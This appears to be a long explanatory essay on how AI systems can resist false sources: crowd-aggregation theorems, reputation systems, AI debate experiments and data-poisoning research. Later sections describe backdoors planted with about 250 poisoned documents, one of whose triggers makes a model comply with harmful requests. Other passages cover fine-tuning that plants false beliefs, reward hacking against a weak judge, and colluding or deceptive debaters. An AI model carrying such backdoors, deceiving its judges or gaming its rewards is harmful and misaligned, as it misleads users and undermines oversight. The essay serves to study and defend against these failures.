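A very large crowd can make up for raters who each judge only a few items. Meister and Valiant (2017) proved in *A Data Prism* that if each rater answers ten yes-or-no questions and the good raters make no mistakes, a program can recover nearly all the right answers even when only slightly more than one rater in 1,024 is good. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. The bad raters can hide the correct pattern only by making all the patterns equally common, and they can't do that if good raters make up more than 1/1,024 of the total. The program can then rule out patterns that are too rare to be correct, and use a limited number of verified answers to choose among the remaining solutions.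 If 1/1,024 or fewer of the raters are good, the bad raters can leave the data with no information.

But the number of raters has to be roughly the number of items raised to the power of the number of items each rater judges. With 1,000 items and ten judgments per rater, that is 10³⁰ raters. With two judgments per rater, it is about a million, which a large website might manage, but then more than a quarter of the raters have to be good.

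### Your own experience as verified data

All these methods need someone to supply verified data. On a website that recommends films or books, each user can do so by rating what she has tried, since she knows her own ratings are honest.

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, worked out how many ratings she needs. They analysed programs whose predictions behave like a mixture of two models, one learned from honest users and one from manipulators. Each time the user rates something, the model that predicted her rating better gains weight. If manipulators supply a fraction r of the data and she has rated n products, the average distortion of the predictions is at most:

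(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

This formula measures distortion in units from information theory, but it also gives a limit on how many extra mistakes the program makes. In the paper's example, a system that would normally predict ratings correctly 80% of the time can still reach 75% when a tenth of the data is fake, if each user first rates 21 products. If half the data were fake, each user would have to rate about 139. The common method of copying recommendations from the most similar users has no such protection, because a manipulator can create accounts that agree with a user about everything except the product he is selling.

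### Sharing experience with strangers

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proved two results about groups of people who want to learn from each other but don't know who is honest. His *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016) considers users who repeatedly choose which of many experts to follow. After each choice, a user sees how well every expert would have done and can post those results for everyone else. Dishonest users can post whatever they like.

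Suppose 10,000 users are choosing among a million websites, and 1,000 of them are honest and have the same needs. If those 1,000 knew each other, they could pool their results, and each would need only a thousandth as many decisions to find the best website as she would need alone. Christiano's method doesn't require knowing who they are, and with it they reach the same average accuracy with about a sixth as many decisions as they would need alone, again leaving out constants. The guarantee applies to every honest group at once, so people with quite different needs can use the same system.

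Christiano's method has each expert learn which users to advise, instead of having each user learn which other users to trust. It keeps a score for every pair of expert and user. If a thousand fake accounts praise a fraudulent website, the website gains influence overall and may reach some honest users. But when its advice turns out badly for one of them, its score for that user falls, and the system soon stops offering them that advice. The fake accounts can keep praising the website, but their praise mostly affects what the system shows to other fake accounts.

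Honest users still do worse than they would if they knew who their allies were. In this example, each user in effect has to find out which of about ten groups she belongs to, and no method can avoid this if the users really do fall into ten separate groups. The system also needs ten billion scores, one for each pair of website and user. The hardest requirement to meet in practice is that users find out how good every expert's advice was, including advice they didn't take. Christiano left open the case where users see only the result of their own choice.

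A patient liar can also exploit simpler systems that weight experts by their record. Bayraktar (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, studied an expert who decides before every prediction whether to tell the truth. This expert could cause additional losses under a standard weighting rule, but an adaptive version of the rule was more resistant.

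### Trading favours with people who may cheat

Christiano's other result, in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), concerns people who deal with each other directly. In the paper's main example, users sometimes get the chance to do each other favours. The giver loses a little, and the receiver gains more than that on average but sometimes gains nothing. If Bob says that he got nothing from Alice, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice only pretended to help, or Bob is lying.

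The honest users would do best by helping each other and ignoring everyone else. Christiano's system gets them close to that result without identifying them, even if most users are cheats who work together. A central program sets a trust level for each pair of users, which is the probability that they will deal with each other. Everyone starts with full trust. As results come in, the program makes small adjustments that either raise trust within a group or lower trust between a group and outsiders. If an honest group were doing much worse than it could, such adjustments would have helped it. The program's adjustments work nearly as well as the best ones in hindsight, so an honest group can't keep doing much worse than it could for long.

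The system also has to stop people from accepting favours and never returning them. It keeps a ledger in which users earn credit by helping others and spend it when others help them. Credit becomes more valuable to a user as it runs out, so nobody's balance reaches zero. Christiano found that in some simpler schemes, manipulators could hoard credit until honest users had too little left to trade with each other.

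The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If half the users are honest, and a favour costs 1 and is worth 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, the honest users' possible loss is larger than their gain until each has had about 4,000 rounds, assuming the constant is 1. After a thousand times as many rounds, the possible loss falls to a tenth of the gain. Some loss is unavoidable, because Christiano also proved that honest users have to deal with cheats often enough to tell them apart from unlucky people. In this setting, an agent that refused to let any cheat profit could not learn whom to trust.

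Each extra dishonest account adds to the loss, so the system still needs a way to stop one person from opening many accounts. It also only approves or rejects deals that users propose, and can't pick the best of a hundred merchants. But there is a proof that it resists manipulation. Christiano's 2016 version of the paper compares the usual state of reputation systems to cryptography before the modern era, when people improvised techniques with little formal understanding of how secure they were.

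### Which facts these methods can protect

These theorems require many comparable data points and a quantity that means the same thing in all of them. They also require an honest group whose members agree about that quantity and don't all make the same mistakes. Taxi fares, temperature readings, product ratings and labels for fraudulent emails fit these conditions well. A purchasing AI could use something like Christiano's method to choose suppliers, because it soon finds out whether the goods arrived.

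The theorems apply poorly to the web as a whole. Even if 99% of web pages were honest, α could be much lower than 0.99 for a particular question, because only pages about that question count. When one researcher invented an eye disease, everything written about it at first came from her, so honest pages about the boiling point of water were no help. A fraudster can also publish as many pages as he likes, which pushes α towards zero. Counting long-established organisations instead of pages would make α harder to manipulate, but for many questions that would leave too few data points for the theorems to apply.

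Most of the guarantees also concern averages. Yan and Van Roy point out that their guarantee doesn't protect any particular product, and Meister and Valiant show that a program may be unable to get every item right without verifying a large share of them. A directory with a million correct phone numbers and one fake would meet almost any standard of average accuracy, but a scammer needs only the fake one. Likewise, the supplement website could pass because it was accurate about vitamins, even though it lied about its own product.

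A short list could still help with the phone number. The AI could show Rivlin every number with substantial support and let him check them against his booking confirmation. He would need only that one trusted document, which he probably already had. This would work much better than counting pages, but only if the scammer's pages had not pushed the real number out of the search results.

In the care home, whether the AI can learn despite false data depends on who supplies the data. If residents could tell the AI each morning whether the previous evening had suited them, it could learn from their answers even if some staff sent in false ones. The residents wouldn't all have to like the same bedtime, since Christiano's guarantee covers each group with shared tastes separately. But if every answer reaches the AI through the staff, it may have no genuine data to learn from.

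Many important claims don't come with comparable data. A historian may have a single letter about a private meeting, and a jury may have one witness to a murder. Scientists may accept the same measurements and disagree only about what explains them. An AI can't settle such a dispute by sorting reports into groups, so it has to examine the arguments or find someone with a reason to look for flaws in them.

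## Making sources challenge one another

A beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if another champion responds and the two play to the end, the beginner can count the score and see who won. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether a claim is true may still be able to judge an argument about it, as long as someone who knows the subject has a reason to look for mistakes. Goldman's novice also watched experts argue, but the proposals below reward the experts for finding flaws.

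Most of this research has people or weaker AI systems judging stronger ones. An AI could use the same methods to judge human sources.

### A crowd with one or two honest members

Paul Christiano made a rough proposal of this kind in Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*. He imagines having ten programs, each as capable as a person. One or two probably want to help him and the others may be malicious, but he doesn't know which are which. He would run them like this:

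1. Each program receives a budget of points. It runs slowly unless it spends points on extra computing power.
2. Any program can propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot or a message to Christiano. It claims that he would approve, and estimates what he would pay for the time it spent on the idea.
3. Any other program can challenge the action or the price. The two programs argue, and Christiano decides who is right.
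4. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the proposer collects its payment. If a challenge succeeds, Christiano cancels the action and the proposer pays the challenger.

For example, a program might propose sending $5,000 to a new supplier and ask for 5 points. Another program objects, with a photograph showing that the supplier's address is an empty field. Christiano checks the address, cancels the payment and moves 20 points from the proposer to the challenger. A program that keeps proposing frauds will run out of points, and the program that catches it can use the points it gains to get more computing power.

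Christiano said he didn't know whether this would work, and guessed that it would work only if the arguments between the programs did. He might have to settle a huge number of these arguments, which would be complicated and between very intelligent programs, with almost none of his own time. He also left many details open, though he hoped an honest program would point out weaknesses in the rules and suggest fixes.

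Christiano thought the simpler approach of finding the helpful programs and switching off the rest might be very hard, because there may be no easy way to tell what a program's goals are, and perhaps none of the ten is helpful in every situation. He also considered using programs whose only goal is to collect points. Collusion is then a serious concern, since two such programs might earn more by cooperating than by exposing each other.

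### Betting on the verdict

Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) proposes a way to save the judge's time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many trees North America has, and Judy, the judge, knows nothing about trees. Judy asks them to bet on which of them she would agree with if she heard the whole argument. If Alice is lying and knows that Bob can prove it, she shouldn't be willing to bet much, and Judy can side with Bob without hearing either of them.

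If both are confident, their bets can pay for Judy's time. Suppose each thinks they have at least a two-thirds chance of winning, and so will risk $200 to win $100. Judy accepts both bets and hears the argument. She collects $200 from the loser, pays $100 to the winner, and keeps $100 whoever wins.

Alice and Bob can also bet on parts of the argument. They might disagree about how many trees there are east of the Mississippi, then in one state, and eventually on a single hill, where somebody can count them. In a long argument, they would bet points that represent minutes of Judy's attention, and anyone who ran out could make no more claims. Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, no bet should exceed 1/√N of all the points, because otherwise luck would matter too much. With a hundred claims, the limit would be a tenth of the points.

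The bets only predict what Judy would believe. If a clever liar could convince her, the odds will favour the lie, and she may accept it without ever hearing the argument for it.

### Narrowing a claim to one checkable step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a simpler contest for training AI systems. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They can give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie.

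The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story because an opponent needs to find only one flaw to refute it.

One of their examples concerns counting prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000. There are really 168, but the judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers. The debate could go like this:

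- Alice has to say how many primes are in each half. She says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 from 501 to 1,000. Bob, who knows the right counts, says the second figure is wrong.
- Alice splits the second half again, claiming 37 primes up to 750 and 37 above it. Bob says the figure for the numbers above 750 is wrong.
- After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. Alice has to claim that 901 is prime, and Bob points out that it is 17 times 53.

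The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up in each round and then do one multiplication. A debate over a trillion numbers would need only about 40 rounds.

Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove a more general result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any question that a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. If only one debater spoke, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a proof she can check quickly. They call this an analogy, because real debaters and judges are not perfect.

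They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. Then an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. When the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the liar could deceive the judge only by choosing misleading ones.

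### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he always knew which half contained the false count. The *obfuscated arguments problem* arises when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that at least one of her ten statements is false, but he can only guess which. If he challenges the wrong one, he is disputing a true statement. The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but there may be no such test for a long argument about medicine or economics.

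*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice earns points mainly for correctly identifying Bob's errors.

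Suppose only one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob gives each of Alice's statements a 90% chance of being true, but says one of them must be false. Since Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she will usually pick a true statement, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and hides the problem again, he will be off by about 1 point. She earns very little this way, so Bob can win without finding the factor.

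The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by expressing a little doubt about every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, which means that small chances of error in its parts can't add up to a large chance that its conclusion is wrong. They measure this with a number, ρ (rho):

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × chance that any given part is wrong

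Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and somebody claims that most studies support it. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of error, the proof could be certain to contain a mistake. The protocol will reject a true claim if an honest prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

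Their proof has other drawbacks. Each extra part that Alice adds when she splits a claim multiplies the computing power Bob may need by about eight. An honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every round. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, it is 1/4,096 of what the last round can be worth, which is a very weak signal to train an AI on. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three members of the team later corrected it.

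### Do people judge better after a debate?

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't, and debate worked better than consultancy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from this earlier work that some of debate's success came from revealing evidence, not from helping judges to check it. Revealing evidence would still help an AI reading the web, because the AI often hasn't seen the evidence that matters.

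In consultancy, judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result, according to evidence cited in *Confirmation bias* (2025). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Irving and colleagues worried that people might stick to what they already believed. Two later experiments tested this by asking people their opinions before and after the argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,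 but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about unfamiliar scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One consultant | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

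In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. The consultant was most harmful when arguing for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. About half of those judges, who heard no opponent defend their original answer, changed their minds.

Carro and colleagues' 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds. The final accuracy of 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and the debate group happened to start below 50%, so some of the gain may be luck. Combining several judges' votes after the debate, with more weight for confident judges, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question with each other after the debate added nothing.

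### When the judge is also an AI

An AI that filters what people tell it would have to judge the debates itself, and AI judges have had mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, which resembles the position of an AI that has already been deceived. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from about 4% to 20% after the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. So an AI can't rely on debate to undo a lie it already believes.

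Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it could agree or object, and a weaker model judged the answer. Debate beat consultancy for three of the pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than under consultancy, while rejecting about as many of the right ones.

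In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer less often after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation for the failures as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that a single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, so an AI might not need a long debate.

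*SLMJury* (2026) also found the shared mistakes that weaken panels of AI judges. Its best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge. When the models discussed their answers, no group did better than its strongest member alone.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two AI advisers work through their differences together. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but made them slightly worse for stronger ones. The method also seems riskier with hostile sources, because two liars could agree on a false answer.

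### When the better persuader is lying

Soon after Irving and colleagues' proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debaters who were much better than them at persuasion and deception. AI systems have since become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in almost 19,000 written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the political issues and received about eight hours' pay to research them. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

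These experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether their beliefs became more accurate. The AI's advantage seems to have come from giving people more information faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A reader can't check dozens of claims in a few minutes, so a persuader who makes more claims may be more convincing whether or not they are true.

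Debate might cancel this advantage by putting an equally good persuader on each side, but it then helps only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. One result from Carro and colleagues casts doubt on whether it is. After a debate, panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussed the answer. A judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. However, the judges with wrong answers may just have been less likely to change their answers in general, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

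A critic can also learn to deceive the judge, but adding one can still help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the trained model got better at winning approval for wrong answers, and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers instead of accepted ones.

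This worked only because they limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that they also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated mistake. An AI that judges human sources faces the same choice between letting them write as much as they like, which rewards length, and keeping them brief, which may lead it to reject a true claim that needs a long explanation.

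### Keeping the challengers independent

These methods all need at least one challenger who knows enough to find the flaw and is either honest or has something to gain from exposing the lie. Rivals often have something to gain, so a hotel will mention the inspection score that a competitor leaves out. But nobody may be watching when a scammer posts a fake phone number. Royal Caribbean would want to challenge the number, but the AI would have to ask the company before giving it to Rivlin.

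The challenger also needs evidence that the judge can check, such as Rivlin's booking confirmation. If two historians disagree about what was said at a meeting that left no records, the judge of their debate may learn only which of them argues better.

Finally, the sources must not work together. Suppose a fraud is worth $5,000 and the reward for exposing it is $500. The fraudster can offer a challenger $1,000 to stay quiet, and both come out ahead. With ten independent challengers, he would have to pay each more than $500, which adds up to more than the fraud is worth. But if he secretly runs all ten accounts, he doesn't have to pay anyone. Two copies of the same AI may also fail to challenge a false belief because they share it, even if they aren't colluding.

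In the care home, the AI could invite a resident's daughter to challenge what the staff say about bedtimes. She doesn't benefit from making their shifts easier, and she may know that her mother always stayed up for the ten o'clock news. But she might be remembering what her mother liked years ago, and the AI can't tell from the argument alone who is right.

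## What language models absorb from false training text

Two copies of a language model can share a false belief because they learned it from the same training text. No judge or challenger takes part in training, and the model reads an enormous number of claims, most of which nobody has checked for it.

### How prediction turns repetition into answers

Training repeats one small step a huge number of times. A program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The program then looks at which token really came next and adjusts the model's *parameters*, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable in that place. The aim is to reduce a penalty:

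penalty = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 100 pages contain the words "Royal Caribbean's customer service number is", followed by the real number on 90 pages and a scammer's number on the other 10. If we treat the whole number as one token, a model that gives the real number a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that gives it 99% is closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 0.47 because its penalty on the ten scam pages is so large. Training therefore pushes the model towards 90%, the share of pages with the real number. If the scammer adds another 800 pages, training pushes the model towards 90% for the false number.

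The training penalty depends only on how well the model predicted the next word. It is calculated the same way for true and false sentences, so it doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

Truth can still help indirectly, because the real number also appears in travel agents' advice and forum complaints, and a model that has learned it will predict those pages better too. But this benefit comes from agreement between texts, and planted pages can also agree with each other. Developers later train the model to answer questions helpfully, often by having people rate its answers, but raters can correct only the errors they recognise.

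### What 250 documents can do

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. Researchers who studied it used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text. If the required share were 0.1%, poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens would take roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

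Souly and colleagues studied planted behaviours, which researchers call *backdoors*. They didn't test whether 250 web pages can make any model believe something false about the world. In one experiment, poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally. In a second experiment the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in a third it made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In each case the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

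An attacker probably needs fewer documents to make a model respond to a trigger phrase than to make it repeat a false claim about a well-known subject. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so it does little to counteract the attacker's documents, whereas many accurate pages contradict the false claim.

### How firmly a model holds a planted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to plant false beliefs in language models. They counted a model as believing a claim to the extent that it used the claim in related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally much like things it had learned in the ordinary way. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the plainly false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

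They compared three ways of planting these claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. They stated the claim persuasively in the model's instructions, edited the parameters that seemed to store the fact, or *fine-tuned* the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, in this case on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

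Editing the parameters worked poorly. Putting a claim in the instructions affected the model's answers, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Fine-tuning had a much deeper effect. For example, one model was fine-tuned to treat 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the correct temperature for baking cakes. Researchers could then ask it to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, and check whether the false temperature affected the result. Fine-tuned claims usually did affect the results of such tasks, except for the most egregious ones.

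Arguing with the fine-tuned models had little effect. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, but this lowered belief only slightly. When Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate, the models often responded with counterarguments that cited details from the false documents. Letting the models reason for longer didn't consistently help either. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. This agrees with the earlier finding that debate did little for AI judges that began with a false belief.

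Models learned the egregiously false claims less robustly. A model taught a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Researchers can also look inside a model with a *probe*, a simple program that learns to tell from the model's internal activity whether a statement it is processing is true or false. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted claims as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to catch planted falsehoods in a smaller model. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed every one about events after the model's original training ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A deceiver would usually choose plausible claims like these.

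Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to side with the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant their backdoor. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Slocum and colleagues concentrated their documents in a short extra stage of training, while Souly and colleagues scattered theirs throughout training.

The documents didn't need to be independent for the models to repeat the false claim. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied collection with 40,000 paraphrases of a single account, the models were about as likely as before to give the false answer to a direct question. An ideal reader would have counted those paraphrases as one source. Training on many kinds of document did, however, make the models much more likely to apply the claim to related problems.

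### When the text admits that it is false

A human reader would discount a document that opened with a notice that it was fake. Slocum and colleagues put such a notice at the top of every training document, stating that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were untrue.

The notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. It either didn't use that ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway. This may partly explain why the jokes and confessions in the bixonimania papers did so little to protect chatbots, if any of them learned about the disease in training.

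Another condition did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend to the user that a false account was true. The instruction included the account and labelled it as false. In training, the model practised giving answers that fitted the account. When the researchers removed the instruction and asked their questions normally, the model no longer gave the false answers.

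Their hypothesis is that the model learned the claims as lines for a role, which left what it says in its normal character unchanged. A plain warning gives the model no such role. The model still has to predict the false sentences that follow, and the easiest way to do that may be to treat them as true. However, the same instruction only reduced belief in the false claims, and didn't always prevent it, when it was placed above ordinary documents instead of conversations. Ordinary documents make up most training text.

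### Decisions that direct questions miss

The obvious way to check a model for a planted falsehood is to ask about it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the answer predicts how the model will act when a decision depends on that claim. Alber and colleagues (2025) had also looked beyond short answers in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They studied medical falsehoods and, according to Tian and Rizoiu, used a blinded clinical review to judge how harmful the models' writing was.

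Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching copies on the same text with the true capitals. Each model then helped a simple program play a game in which it has to pick the right capital from eight cards with city names. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. One wrong answer isn't enough to change the choice. The program always follows the same rule, so its choices change only if the model's answers do.

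Here are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital, after true training | Game picks false capital, after false training | Game picks right capital, after true training | Game picks right capital, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
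| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

When asked directly, the models nearly always preferred the false capital to the true one, but it was seldom picked in the game. They had learned to complete a sentence with "Berlin" but did not rely on the false claim in other questions. Given Slocum and colleagues' finding about variety, one reason may be that Tian and Rizoiu's false statements were short and repetitive.

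The false training also caused errors with no obvious connection to the lie. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of them. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, the program can end up at a third city.

A model that answered a direct question correctly could also choose the false capital in a game. In a version with 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The false training had greatly weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it, and a test that records only whether an answer is right or wrong can't detect that.

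General exams are even less sensitive. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions across many subjects. A copy trained on the true capitals lost almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

### A story that outlives its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. This kind of falsehood is hard to catch with a filter that only checks whether a number appears in official records, because the number is real but attached to the wrong claim.

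The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions, or neutral text, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 answers came from those prompts.

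Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an audit that searched for the false figure would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately. Training on passages that said "arrests for arson" produced the false story even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. The claim of arson arrests then appeared in 58% of answers, compared with none when the passages described charges instead.

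The posts may also have affected decisions based on the number. As training went on, 183 nearly disappeared from the model's answers, but those answers led to more wrong decisions about whether more than 50 or 100 people had been charged. By the end, 86 of 96 such decisions were wrong. The posts can't account for all of these errors, because the model trained on neutral text got 68 wrong. The case study covers only one family of claims and a few training runs.

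### Removing false text, before or after training

The simplest remedy is to remove false documents before training. A filter that caught 90% of the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack might have stopped it, since only 25 would have remained and 100 were too few to work. But an attacker can respond by publishing more, and the filter has to recognise the documents. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a filter strict enough to catch a sensible-looking page with the wrong oven temperature will throw out good pages too. None of the experiments in this section tested such a filter.

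A developer who discovers a lie after training can delete the documents that contain it and retrain the model from scratch, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper repairs have had mixed results. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, this slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When Tian and Rizoiu tried the same with the false capitals, their Qwen models gave the false answer on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Their clean text left out the affected countries, such as France, so nothing in it corrected what the models had learned about them.

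Training on the true statements worked better, at least on direct questions. In one experiment, models trained on false capitals in place of the true ones preferred the right answer at least 96% of the time after correction. In the game, however, they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

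The lie was no longer causing the errors, since the game picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The corrected models answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was right. Training them on one set of capitals and then another seems to have damaged their general ability to answer this kind of question.

This result comes from three runs of one model. In a milder version of the experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game after correction was 82.7%, and the poisoned models didn't do consistently worse than clean ones. The milder version is closer to the web, where a lie about a familiar subject usually appears alongside many true pages. The harsher result may be more relevant to a subject that only the liar has written about.

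### Teaching a model which sources to trust

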